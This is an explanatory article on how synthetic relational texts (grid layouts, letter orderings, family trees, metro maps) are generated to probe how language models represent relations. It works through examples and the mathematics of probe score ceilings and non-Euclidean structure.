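# Building and judging synthetic text datasets that test how language models represent relations

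## What these datasets are for

Researchers sometimes use machine-generated texts to test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, represent the relations a text describes, and in what form. A generator first creates a small network of relations and then turns it into a few plain sentences: *The ball is left of the plane. The shirt is above the ball. The plane is left of the coin.* If the objects sit on a square grid and each sentence links two neighbouring cells, then the shirt is further left than the coin, although no sentence mentions both. A model that gets this right by working it out must somehow represent the shirt as above the ball and the ball as two cells left of the coin.

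In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) call the network behind such a text a relational graph. Its nodes are entities, connected by typed, directed links. Each link is a triple of two entities and a relation type, so the scene above becomes (ball, plane, left of), (shirt, ball, above) and (plane, coin, left of). Because links are directed, swapping the ball and the plane in the first triple gives a different scene, but *The plane is right of the ball* expresses the same link as the original triple. With two wordings for each of the three links and six possible sentence orders, even this small graph has 48 descriptions.

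Generated scenes also keep a model from relying on memorised facts. If a model correctly places Lisbon west of Madrid, it may have learned this from any of thousands of training documents, so the answer tells a researcher little about how it processes the prompt. There is no general fact about whether a shirt is above a ball. Diego-Simón and colleagues draw the objects in their scenes from a pool of 13 names, so the four places in the scene above can be filled with different names in 17,160 ways. The model cannot have memorised the links and has to take them from the prompt, but it can still use what it learned in training about the words themselves. In the family trees of the same dataset, relation types are fairly easy to read off even in the model's first layers. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute this to the gender of the names, since a model can rule out James as somebody's daughter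 from the name alone.

### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector using the tokens before it. The vector for *ball* therefore starts out the same in every text but comes to depend on the sentences before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Diego-Simón and colleagues choose entity names that are single tokens and end each text with a question that lists all the entities ("Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?"). They read the activations at the names in this question, which can reflect the whole description because it comes before them.

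A probe is a second, much smaller model that takes activations as input and predicts a property the researcher already knows. A linear probe computes only weighted sums. It calculates scores $Wh + b$ from an activation $h$, using $W$ and $b$ learned in training, and predicts the property value with the highest score. The researcher trains the probe on some texts and tests it on others.

The probe is restricted to weighted sums because a more powerful decoder could work out the relations itself, and the model would wrongly get the credit. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what several disciplines mean by "representation", gives the retina as an example. The signal that leaves the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but no simple readout can extract it until the brain has processed the signal further. A linear probe therefore tests whether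 information is both present and in a form that the next stage of a network could easily pick up. Even a linear probe needs a control, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also ran their probe on copies of the model with random, untrained weights, where it scored close to chance.

### Two uses of the same text

A researcher can run a behavioural test by asking the model a question and marking its answer, or a representational test by trying to recover the graph from its activations. Marking an answer requires one entry in an answer key, but recovering the graph requires the truth about every pair of entities, including pairs with no link, which means six pairs for four objects. A generator has all this information from the start, whereas an annotator would have to extract it from ordinary prose by hand.

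The older use of these datasets is to mark a model's answers. An early template was bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks built at Facebook and described by Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. A simulation in the style of a text adventure moved characters and objects between rooms, a simple grammar put the events into English, and the state of the simulation supplied the true answers. It used about 150 words and typically had four people, six places and three objects. Each task isolated one skill. One task included both "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?", which contain the same words but have different answers, so a system that ignored word order could not get both right. Weston and colleagues counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy, a threshold they called arbitrary. Their best network, whose training data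 also identified the sentences relevant to each answer, reached 65% on the relative positions of coloured shapes and 36% on finding a path between rooms. It stayed below 95% on both tasks even with ten times as many training examples.

Those were failures of 2015 networks, but later benchmarks still use the method. CLUTRR tests reasoning about family relations, and Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, uses StepGame to test spatial reasoning over several steps. Weston and colleagues offered bAbI to complement real data rather than replace it. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) takes a similar view, that the small vocabulary suits systematic evaluation but may limit how far the results generalise.

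### Why answers and structure come apart

A researcher places sixteen unrelated words on a four-by-four grid, wanders from cell to neighbouring cell writing down the word in each, and asks a model to continue the resulting string. Any neighbour of the last word is a correct continuation.

A model could continue the walk correctly by reconstructing the grid. It could also find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy the word that followed it, which is always a valid step. Counting correct continuations can't distinguish these two explanations, so Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, examined a model's activations on walks that mixed two different graphs. They found both graphs represented at once in separate directions of the activation space, which copying alone does not readily explain. Altering the activations in late layers almost fully transferred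 the model's preference from one graph to the other. They concluded that the model infers the structure and copies earlier steps in parallel.

Networks in general can behave alike while working differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow identical laws at a given delay. Observing inputs and outputs at that delay can't distinguish them, however many trials are run, but recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports a similar result in networks that weren't specially constructed to match. Pairs with different training histories ended up within about a quarter of a percentage point in accuracy, on average, but their internal representations still differed measurably.

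The same grid of words shows the opposite failure. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave such walks to four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. As the walk grew longer, the distances between the words' activations came to match the distances on the grid. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it formed the beginning of their own reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before their answer, although the grid was about as easy to read from the activations in both cases.

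In a second task, the prompt followed the walk with a few examples of a rule, such as "go to the word two cells down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word instead of continuing the walk. The best accuracy on the four-by-four grid was roughly 40%. Some of the same models passed 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so they were able to apply the rule itself. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if a researcher can decode it but it has no causal effect on the response, and "deployable" if it does have one.

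These results need careful interpretation because a walk only implies its grid, whereas a description states each link. The gain from listing the coordinates suggests that stated structure is easier. Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which did better on words arranged in a line but very poorly on grids. They could only score these models' answers because they had no access to the activations, and newer models have since replaced both.

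Baker and colleagues distinguish four things that may be true of an internal state: it carries information, the information is useful for the task, the information is in a usable format, and the system actually uses it. A linear probe gives evidence about the first and third, and the dataset's designer settles the second by choosing the question. Testing the fourth requires intervening on the activations. Diego-Simón and colleagues show why use should be treated separately. When their probe misread the type of a relation, the model's answers also tended to be worse, but they found no such correlation when the probe was wrong about which entities were linked.

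### Binding and the demand for compositional structure

The probe has to find more than a list of the things in the text. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the example of a green square and a blue circle. A model that registers green, blue, square and circle still cannot give the colour of the square unless it links each colour to its shape. This link is called binding. In the larger models of two families, Feng and Steinhardt found vectors that act as tags on entities and the attributes that go with them. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, object that most work of this kind used very short texts with a handful of pairs. In a longer passage, one entity takes part in several relations, as the ball does in the opening scene, and the model must keep track of both the relation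 and the partner.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised this problem against connectionism, the programme of explaining thought by networks of simple connected units, from which today's language models descend. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and called this systematicity. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book could know one sentence without the other, because they would have learned each entry separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that ordinary speakers understand both because the two thoughts have compositional structure, meaning that they consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. By the same reasoning, a model tested on these datasets should be able to represent "B helps A" if it can represent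 "A helps B", and should distinguish the two.

A list of features doesn't capture who does what to whom. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by switching on units for John as agent, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, Sally as patient, loving and hating. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switches on the same units. Adding a unit for every combination, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate the two sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the number of units then grows towards the number of sentences in the language.

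Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, a paper that began as a reply to them, showed how vectors can do better. Give every role a vector and every filler, the thing that occupies a role, another. To bind the two, multiply each number in one by each number in the other, and then add up the results for all the pairs. Let A be $(2, 1)$ and B be $(0, 3)$, and let the role of helper be $(1, 0)$ and that of the one helped $(0, 1)$. Then

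$$\text{A helps B} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{B helps A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Simply adding the vectors of A and B would give $(2, 4)$ for both sentences. In the tables, the first column shows the helper and the second shows the one helped, and both sentences use the same few vectors. The helper and the one helped can be recovered exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

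Defenders of the classical view replied with a dilemma, which McLaughlin (2009) sets out in *Systematicity redux*. A connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by building symbols with parts out of network units merely implements the classical theory. A probe will not settle that dispute, which is about what would count as a rival theory of mind, but whether trained models contain anything like Smolensky's products is an empirical question. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted such products to the activations of current models for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The fit accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the three language models they tested, and more than 90% in models built to summarise sentences as vectors. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers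 a single link in a fixed sentence pattern, with roles the researchers specified, and a graph with several links, worded in many ways, is a harder test.

Diego-Simón and colleagues set that test in five domains:

- Variable ordinality puts letters in order of size: "*x* is greater than *z*."
- Spatial layouts place objects on a two-dimensional grid: "The ball is left of the plane."
- Thematic roles have people of various professions follow or help one another: "The farmer is helped by the teacher."
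- Family trees link people by kinship: "Amelia is the mother of James."
- Metro maps link landmarks along lines that may cross: "The mall is one stop after the lake on line A."

The polar probe uses the distance between two entities' vectors to detect whether they are linked, and the direction to identify the type of link. In the first three domains, a flat space can represent the whole graph this way, with all relations of the same type pointing in the same direction. Family trees and metro maps do not fit exactly in a flat space, and their graphs need different construction rules.

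## Generating spatial layouts and orderings

A generator can guarantee that a network fits in a flat space by placing the entities there first and then deriving the links from their positions. Diego-Simón and colleagues use one short program to build their orderings, spatial layouts and thematic roles this way. The positions exist before any sentence does, so a description cannot contradict itself.

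### The grid sampler

The program needs two numbers, the number of entities $n$ and the number of dimensions $d$. It then goes through these steps:

1. Occupy one cell, the origin.
2. Choose an occupied cell, an axis and a sign (plus or minus), all at random, and look at the neighbouring cell in that direction.
3. Occupy that cell if it is free, and reject the draw if it is not. Repeat from step 2 until there are $n$ occupied cells.
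4. Assign the entities to the cells at random, and one relation type to each axis.
5. Compare every entity with every other. If the second lies exactly one positive step from the first along some axis, add a link of that axis's type.

Step 5 counts only positive steps, so each pair of neighbours gets one link rather than two. A two-dimensional layout therefore has two relation types, one horizontal and one vertical, although the sentences use four phrases.

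With $d = 1$, the row of occupied cells can grow only at its ends, so the result is always a chain of $n$ entities and $n-1$ links. The text expresses each link as "*x* is greater than *z*" or "*z* is less than *x*". Chains of the same length differ only in their sequence of names, but five letters from the pool of 13 can still form 154,440 different chains.

With $d = 2$, the shape and the number of links also vary. Four objects usually have three links, but they have four if they form a square, because step 5 also links neighbours that the growth did not join. The third cell makes a bend with probability 2/3, and two of the eight possible next steps then fill the missing corner, so about one four-object layout in six is a square. The length of the text can therefore vary even when the number of entities is fixed.

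### A layout with five objects

Suppose the sampler starts at the origin and takes two steps to the right. It then grows upwards from the first cell and from the third, and the random assignment puts the ball at (0,0), the plane at (1,0), the clock at (2,0), the shirt at (0,1) and the key at (2,1):

```
shirt    .      key
ball   plane   clock
```

Step 5 finds four links:

- The ball is left of the plane.
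- The plane is left of the clock.
- The ball is below the shirt.
- The clock is below the key.

The shirt and the key have an empty cell between them and so no link. Reworded and reordered, the four links yield 384 descriptions.

Diego-Simón and colleagues score a probe on the existence of links by comparing the distances it predicts with the shortest-path distances in the graph. The shortest-path distance between two entities is the smallest number of links that connects them. In this layout, the links form a bent path from the shirt through the ball, the plane and the clock to the key. The shirt and the key are four links apart but only two units apart on the grid. The table lists both distances for all ten pairs, with their ranks from smallest to largest. Tied pairs each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

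| Pair | Path distance | Rank | Straight-line distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball, plane | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| plane, clock | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| ball, shirt | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| clock, key | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| plane, shirt | 2 | 6 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 5.5 |
| plane, key | 2 | 6 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 5.5 |
| ball, clock | 2 | 6 | 2 | 7.5 |
| ball, key | 3 | 8.5 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 9.5 |
| clock, shirt | 3 | 8.5 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 9.5 |
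| shirt, key | 4 | 10 | 2 | 7.5 |

The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks. It asks only whether two lists put the pairs in the same order, so the probe's units do not matter. Both columns of ranks average 5.5. After subtracting that average and multiplying across each row, the four linked pairs contribute 9 each, ball and clock 1, ball and key 12, clock and shirt 12, and shirt and key 9, while the other two rows contribute nothing. The total is 70. The squared deviations add up to 75 for path distance and 76 for straight-line distance, so

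$$\rho = \frac{70}{\sqrt{75 \times 76}} \approx 0.93.$$

Even if a model had a perfect map of this scene and a probe read it without error, the score would be 0.93 instead of 1. The shirt and the key account for more than half of the squared differences in rank. Measuring distances on the map in grid steps instead of straight lines lowers the score to 0.90 because it creates more ties.

A probe could reach 1 on this layout by straightening the path, placing the shirt, ball, plane, clock and key at equal intervals along a line. But then the step down from the shirt to the ball would point the same way as the step right from the ball to the plane, and the probe could no longer distinguish the two relation types. This conflict does not arise in one dimension, where path distance and grid distance are the same.

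The layout is still Euclidean for single links, since each link has length 1, every unlinked pair is further apart, and each relation type has its own direction. Only the order of the longer distances is wrong. This flaw is small, but the best existence scores in the study are around 0.80, so a ceiling of 0.93 accounts for about a third of the gap between those scores and 1. A designer who expects a model to build a map could use grid distance as the target, or calculate the ceiling for each graph and report it beside the score.

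### How many objects to include

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) described minimal two-object scenes with sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They used 61 object names (*lamp* appears twice) and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind), and kept a tenth of the objects for testing. A linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, identified the relation with 100% accuracy at all three layers they examined.

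That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the probe read the activation at the end of the sentence, just after the relation phrase, and could get every answer right by detecting which of six phrases had occurred. Two-object scenes also cannot test whether a model assembles several facts into one layout, because they contain no unlinked pairs whose relation it would have to infer.

Such short sentences can show how the directions for different relations lie relative to one another. Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activation space to its three main dimensions and found that opposites such as *left* and *right* were within about 12 degrees of pointing in exactly opposite directions at the deepest of the three layers. The sum of the vectors for *above* and *right* was also close to the vector for "diagonally above and right". The average error across the four diagonals of a plane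 was 6 degrees. In the full activation space, the same errors were far larger, averaging 67 degrees for the diagonals, so this regular geometry describes only a small part of what the model represents.

They also added these directions to the model's activations and asked it where the object was. The answer followed the added direction in 74.3% of 600 trials. Success varied widely by relation, from 100 out of 100 trials for *above*, *below* and *left* to 5 out of 100 for *behind*.

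Larger scenes test more but are harder to decode. Diego-Simón and colleagues kept the number of entities fixed within each dataset and found that scores were lower on datasets with more entities. They attribute this to the rapid growth in the number of possible graphs. For layouts, a lower ceiling may explain part of the drop. Removing the key from the worked example, for instance, would raise its ceiling from 0.93 to 0.98. Orderings have a ceiling of 1 at any length, so a drop in their scores must have another cause.

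### What to state and what to leave out

A chain of ten letters has 45 pairs, nine of them neighbours. The grid sampler links only neighbours, and the text states every link. This keeps descriptions short and leaves the other 36 relations for the model to infer. The drawback is that the linked pairs are exactly the pairs that share a sentence.

When a dataset states only the relations between neighbouring items, language models are less accurate on pairs further apart. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, gave models the relative heights of neighbouring pairs in a made-up ordering of people, then asked about pairs further apart. They also asked for comparisons the models had learned in training, such as which of two countries has more people. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy fell with distance for the made-up heights and rose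 with distance for the familiar facts. Forty human participants, tested on a learned order of seven items and on new items, showed the same reversal.

Russin and colleagues attribute the difference to two strategies. People who have already arranged the items along a line find distant ones easier to tell apart, while people who chain the premises together step by step have more chances to make a mistake as the distance grows. They argue that chaining takes less work for new premises because it doesn't require building the line first.

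Diego-Simón and colleagues read the activations before any question about a particular pair. A model that only chains the stated links on demand would not yet have computed the order, so any order they can decode beyond those links was computed in advance. Their introductory prompt encourages this with an instruction to infer the position of every letter on the number line, but removing the prompt lowered the scores only modestly.

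Training a model on neighbouring pairs, rather than describing them once in text, can arrange its representations of the items along a line. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer networks to compare neighbours in a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items and tested them on all the other pairs. As the networks learned to generalise, the vectors for the items moved into rank order along a single axis. With 15 items, the correlation between position on that axis and true rank was 0.96.

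Singh gives a short argument for why this should happen. Suppose each item has a score $s_i$ along some direction, and training requires neighbouring scores to differ by at least a margin, $s_{i+1} - s_i \ge \gamma$, while penalising long vectors. Any part of a vector that points away from the scoring direction adds length without helping to meet the margin, so the optimal solution puts all the items on one line, with every gap equal to $\gamma$. The argument describes only the optimal solution, not how training reaches it, and in practice the line formed late and decayed with further training. It also concerns an order that a network learns over thousands of updates, which is very different from an order given in a handful of sentences in a prompt.

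A designer may also want to leave out a link between neighbouring objects to test whether a model can infer it. This is impossible in the worked example, because each of its four links is the only connection between two parts of the scene. Without "The plane is left of the clock", the text would describe two separate scenes. The test needs layouts with loops, such as a square of four objects, where any one link follows from the other three.

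In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) use another method to guarantee that answering requires inference. Their generator puts the first entity at the origin of a three-dimensional grid and each later entity one step from an earlier one. The question is where the last entity is relative to the first, and the generator never includes a direct link between those two. Unlike the sampler of Diego-Simón and colleagues, the published procedure doesn't check whether a cell is occupied, so two entities can share a cell.

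They grade difficulty by the number of steps, from 3 to 10, but this number overstates how much reasoning an item needs. A new entity can attach to any earlier one, so many of the facts lie on side branches irrelevant to the question. If the generator picks the earlier entity uniformly at random, an item with three facts requires about 2.3 of them on average, and an item with ten facts only about 3.1, so the extra steps mostly add irrelevant text. This may be one reason why accuracy went up and down with the number of steps instead of falling steadily. An and colleagues attribute that pattern to shifts in how the models process the task.

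They wrote versions of this task in English, Chinese and Arabic, each with 2,000 items for training the probes and 200 for testing. In two further tasks, one had the models follow a series of turns and the other had them track a point through a series of movements. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, answered 49% of the English layout questions correctly, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. A linear probe at the model's best layer accounted for 37% of the variance in the true relative positions. On the point-tracking task, the model answered 62% correctly and the probe accounted for 40% of the variance. On the turns task, the model answered 28% correctly and the probe found no signal.

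Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 4% of the English layout questions right, but a probe on its activations got 38%, the same as the probe on Qwen. The 4% score is far below chance, which suggests that the model failed to produce answers in the required form.

### One possible layout or several

The sampler's answer key is right only if "left of" means "one cell to the left of", which is narrower than its ordinary English meaning. The layout prompt mentions a regular square grid but doesn't specify that each sentence describes immediate neighbours. If the objects need not be adjacent, the five-object description doesn't determine whether the shirt is higher than the key, or how far apart they are. Chains of letters are safer because "greater than" between neighbours fixes the whole order, whatever the gaps.

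A sample item from An and colleagues has more than one defensible answer. B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C and E is right of D, and the model has to give E's position relative to A. The generator's answer is "behind", because one step left and one step right cancel out. But the prompt doesn't specify that the steps are the same length. If they can differ, "left and behind" and "right and behind" fit the facts equally well, and both are among the four options. A model that picks either one is marked wrong for not assuming equal steps.

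In *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, Li, Hogg and Cohn object to the fixed grid steps of bAbI and StepGame on similar grounds, because "east of" normally means only that one coordinate is larger than another. Their benchmark, RoomSpace, takes furnished rooms from a 3D simulator and describes some of the relations between the pieces of furniture. Several arrangements may fit such a partial description, so an answer can be accepted even if it is false in the simulated room. A program searches for positions that satisfy all the stated relations and the model's answer, backtracking whenever it reaches a contradiction, and accepts the answer if it finds any.

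The checker's grid has to suit the scenes. When the descriptions included distances, the search more often failed to find any arrangement on a floor of 9 by 9 tiles than on one of 12 by 12. The descriptions came from rooms that exist in the simulator, so the coarser tiling probably caused the extra failures. Li and colleagues also varied how much of the room the text described. The GPT models of the time became less accurate as the number of objects rose from three to seven. With five objects, they generally became more accurate as the text stated more of the relations, even though this made the text longer.

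Text2Space, introduced in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is a compromise between a fixed grid and an open one. It has 20,000 scenes of two to eight objects and uses eight directions, including the diagonals. The generator works in the opposite order from the grid sampler, choosing relations first. It starts with one object, attaches the others one at a time with randomly chosen relations, and then adds extra relations up to a maximum of 12. Because relations chosen this way can contradict each other, the generator rejects any that conflict with those already in place.

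Only 41.9% of the scenes have a unique layout, but the questions are still fair because the generator asks only about pairs whose relation the text determines. In 52.4% of cases, the text states that relation outright. Each scene comes with a correct drawing in plain characters, so Huang and colleagues could test both whether a model constructs the layout and whether it answers the question. They checked the models' drawings against the stated relations, because comparing them with a single reference drawing would have penalised valid alternatives.

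Across six models, accuracy on questions about the text ranged from 42% to 93%, while scores for drawing the layout ranged from 16% to 54%. Every model answered better when given the correct drawing alongside the text, and worse when it had to make its own drawing first. Huang and colleagues then trained one of the models, Qwen3-30B, on 4,000 examples of turning text into drawings. Its drawing score rose from 29% to 68%. Its accuracy on text questions also rose, from 75% to 82%, even though it answered without drawing anything, suggesting that practice in building layouts helped it reason about the text.

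To test a probe on whole graphs, a researcher would have to discard the ambiguous scenes in Text2Space, which would leave about 8,400.

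## Generating family trees and transit maps

A generator of family trees or metro maps samples links directly, whereas the grid sampler starts from positions. The links follow rules about what a family or a railway can look like, but these rules don't guarantee that the result fits in a flat space. Diego-Simón and colleagues call both domains non-Euclidean. They ask only whether the polar code, with one direction for each relation type, holds among entities a few links apart.

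### Sampling a family

Their family trees obey three constraints:

- Nobody can be their own ancestor. A generator can ensure this by assigning people to generations and letting parent links run only from an older generation to a younger one.
- Parentage must be consistent. Each person has at most one mother and one father, and full siblings share both.
- Inverses must have the right gender. "James is the father of Ben" turns into "Ben is the son of James", but "James is the father of Anna" turns into "Anna is the daughter of James".

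The third rule obscures a difference between family trees and the spatial layouts. "Left of" and "right of" carry the same information, whereas "father of" gives the gender of the parent and "son of" gives the gender of the child. A reader of "Ben is the son of James" can tell that James is the father only because James is a man's name. The pool has six male and seven female names, so the two wordings are equivalent in practice. With invented names of no obvious gender, a generator would have to state each person's gender separately.

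Here is a family of six:

```
  Grace            Henry
    |                |
  James            Amelia
     \              /
      \            /
       Ben  --  Anna
```

Ben and Anna are both children of James and Amelia. The text states seven facts:

- Grace is the mother of James.
- Henry is the father of Amelia.
- James is the father of Ben.
- James is the father of Anna.
- Amelia is the mother of Ben.
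- Amelia is the mother of Anna.
- Anna is the sister of Ben.

This family can be described in 645,120 ways, because each fact has two wordings and the facts can appear in any order. Diego-Simón's dataset has no words for marriage, so James and Amelia are connected only through their children and are two links apart.

### Why families do not fit

Suppose a code uses one step $f$ to go from any child to the father and another step $m$ to go from any child to the mother. If Ben is at position $x$, then James is at $x + f$ and James's mother, Grace, is at $x + f + m$. Amelia is at $x + m$ and her father, Henry, is at $x + m + f$. Addition gives the same result in either order, so

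$$x + f + m = x + m + f,$$

and the paternal grandmother occupies the same point as the maternal grandfather. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because vector addition commutes in all of them. In the family itself, the order matters: the mother of one's father and the father of one's mother are different people. Diego-Simón and colleagues describe this by saying that parent relations compose non-commutatively.

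Grace and Henry are four links apart, further than any other pair in the family, yet the code puts them at distance zero. It also creates two false links. Henry is one step $m$ from James, where James's mother should be, and Grace is where Amelia's father should be.

The children, Ben and Anna, also share a single point, because each has to be one step $f$ from James and one step $m$ from Amelia, and only one point satisfies both. If $f$ and $m$ are perpendicular, the six people occupy only the four corners of a square. The children share one corner, the two grandparents share another, and each parent has one. This arrangement has an existence score of 0.21, compared with 0.93 for the five-object layout, calculated the same way.

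A polar probe identifies relation types only by direction, so links could differ in length. Different lengths can separate Grace from Henry, but they rule out a perfect existence score, because every link has a path distance of 1. They can't separate the siblings, because both lie on the line through James in the direction $f$ and on the line through Amelia in the direction $m$, and two lines in different directions meet at most once. A probe that scores well on a family like this one must therefore let the directions vary from link to link.

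"Sibling of" raises a separate problem because it holds in both directions. If the step from Ben to Anna is $s$, the step back is $-s$, and the two can't point the same way unless Ben and Anna are at the same point. Always pointing from the older sibling to the younger works for two siblings but not for three. Each pair is one link apart, so the three should form an equilateral triangle, whose sides can't all point the same way. Treating "brother of" and "sister of" as opposite directions would work for Ben and Anna, but not for two sisters.

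Diego-Simón and colleagues call the sibling relation many-to-many, since each of three sisters is a sibling of the other two. They give it no direction and count it only towards the distances. It would add up to zero in their answer key anyway, because it holds both ways and the key records $+1$ for a link from one entity to another and $-1$ for the same type of link running back.

### Sampling a metro map

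A metro line is an ordered list of stops, with a link between each stop and the next. Each line is its own relation type, and the order of its stops determines which are "before" or "after" others. An interchange is a stop shared by multiple lines. Path distance is measured along the lines, and changing trains adds nothing to it.

Diego-Simón and colleagues give a full algorithm only for the grid sampler, so anyone building a similar set of metro maps must decide how many lines to draw, how long they should be and how often they may meet. The smallest map with a proper crossing has two lines and five stops:

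```
            pub
             |
  lake --- mall --- court      line A runs left to right
             |                 line B runs top to bottom
            park
```

- The mall is one stop after the lake on line A.
- The court is one stop after the mall on line A.
- The mall is one stop after the pub on line B.
- The park is one stop after the mall on line B.

Straight-line distances can't reproduce the path distances on this map, and the mall with any three of its neighbours is enough to prove it. Put the mall at the origin and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the positions of the lake, the court and the pub. Each is one stop from the mall, so each vector has length 1. The lake and the court are two stops apart, which means that

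$$4 = |a - b|^2 = |a|^2 + |b|^2 - 2\,a \cdot b = 2 - 2\,a \cdot b.$$

Hence $a \cdot b = -1$. Two unit vectors have this dot product only if they point in opposite directions, so $b = -a$. The lake and the pub are also two stops apart, so $c = -a$ by the same argument. But then the court and the pub are at the same point, although they should be two stops apart. The proof doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so it holds for any number.

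The contradiction disappears if only the rank order has to match. If the three neighbours are placed around the mall at angles of 120 degrees, each at distance 1 from it, they are about 1.73 from each other. The three links then tie for the shortest distance and the other three pairs tie for the longest, as they should, so the existence score would be a perfect 1.

Any network without loops can also be laid out so that the squared distance between two points, rather than the distance itself, equals the number of links between them. Each link is a step of length 1 along its own axis, perpendicular to all the others. By Pythagoras, the ends of a path of $d$ links are then $\sqrt{d}$ apart, so the squared distance is $d$. Since $\sqrt{d}$ grows with $d$, this layout also preserves the rank order of the distances.

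The difficulty returns when the code must also identify the lines. Both links of line A must point the same way, so they can't each have their own perpendicular axis. The lake, the mall and the court must lie on one straight line, and the pub, the mall and the park on another. If all links are the same length and the two lines cross at right angles, the lake is 2 from the court but only about 1.41 from the pub, although both are two stops away. The existence score falls to 0.91.

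The same calculation applies to a spatial layout. A ball with one object on each side, one above and one below has the same graph as the crossing at the mall, with two relation types and the same path distances. The grid sampler can produce this shape, and its links fit a polar code, so the hub proof doesn't separate the "Euclidean" domains from the others. The domains differ because larger transit maps can contain two lines that meet at two interchanges, or a circular line. Two lines that meet twice must have the same direction, because the same displacement has to be a multiple of both directions. A circular line can't have a single direction, since equal steps in one direction never lead back to the start.

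In Diego-Simón and colleagues' experiments, type scores were lower for metro maps than for the other domains, peaked in later layers and rose later in training. They consider this consistent with the non-Euclidean structure of the maps. But adding two entities cut the type score by more than half both for metro maps and for thematic roles, whose graphs fit a flat plane by construction. Wording may explain some of the difficulty. The same phrase, "one stop after", is used for every metro line, and only the letter at the end of the sentence distinguishes one relation type from another, whereas relations such as "left of" and "below" have different phrases. Testing maps whose lines have more distinctive names would help to separate the effect of wording from that of non-Euclidean structure.

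### Earlier networks on families and the Underground

Researchers tested neural networks on family trees long before language models could process a description of one. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Each tree supplied 52 facts, each consisting of a person, a relation and another person. The twelve relations included father, mother, nephew and niece. A network with several layers learned the facts and, in doing so, learned to represent features of the people that the input didn't contain, but it generalised poorly when many of the facts were left out of its training.

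Leaving facts out is a fair test only if they can be inferred from the remaining facts. *Learning to predict the next word*, a 2012 lecture, gives the example that if Colleen's father is James and her mother is Victoria, then James's wife must be Victoria. This inference is safe because parents in the dataset are always married to each other. In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton reported better generalisation on family relations than any previously published method. Their approach represents each relation as a linear transformation that turns one person's vector into another's.

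These networks learned one fixed set of facts by adjusting their weights. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced the differentiable neural computer, a neural network that learned to write to and read from a separate memory. It could take in a new graph and answer questions about it without further training. Graves and colleagues trained it on randomly generated graphs, then applied it to specific ones, including part of the London Underground and an invented family tree.

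The Register's *Google DeepMind 'learns' the London Underground map to find best route* (2016) describes the map as a graph, with stations as nodes and connections as edges. The best route was the one with the fewest stops rather than the shortest travel time. Diego-Simón's metro maps also measure distance in stops. One question about the family was "who is Freya's maternal uncle". To answer it, the network had to find Freya's mother and then the mother's brother. Reversing the steps gives the mother of Freya's brother, who is usually Freya's mother.

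Memorisation was not a problem when using the real Underground, because this network had never been trained on text about London. A modern language model has seen such text in training and could have memorised parts of the map.

### Relations as matrices

Matrices can represent this family, which vector addition could not, because the order in which they are multiplied matters. One matrix can map a child's vector to the father's, and another can map it to the mother's. Starting from Ben, applying the father matrix and then the mother matrix leads to James and then Grace, while the reverse order leads to Amelia and then Henry. A matrix can also map two different vectors to the same one, so Ben and Anna can have the same mother without having the same vector.

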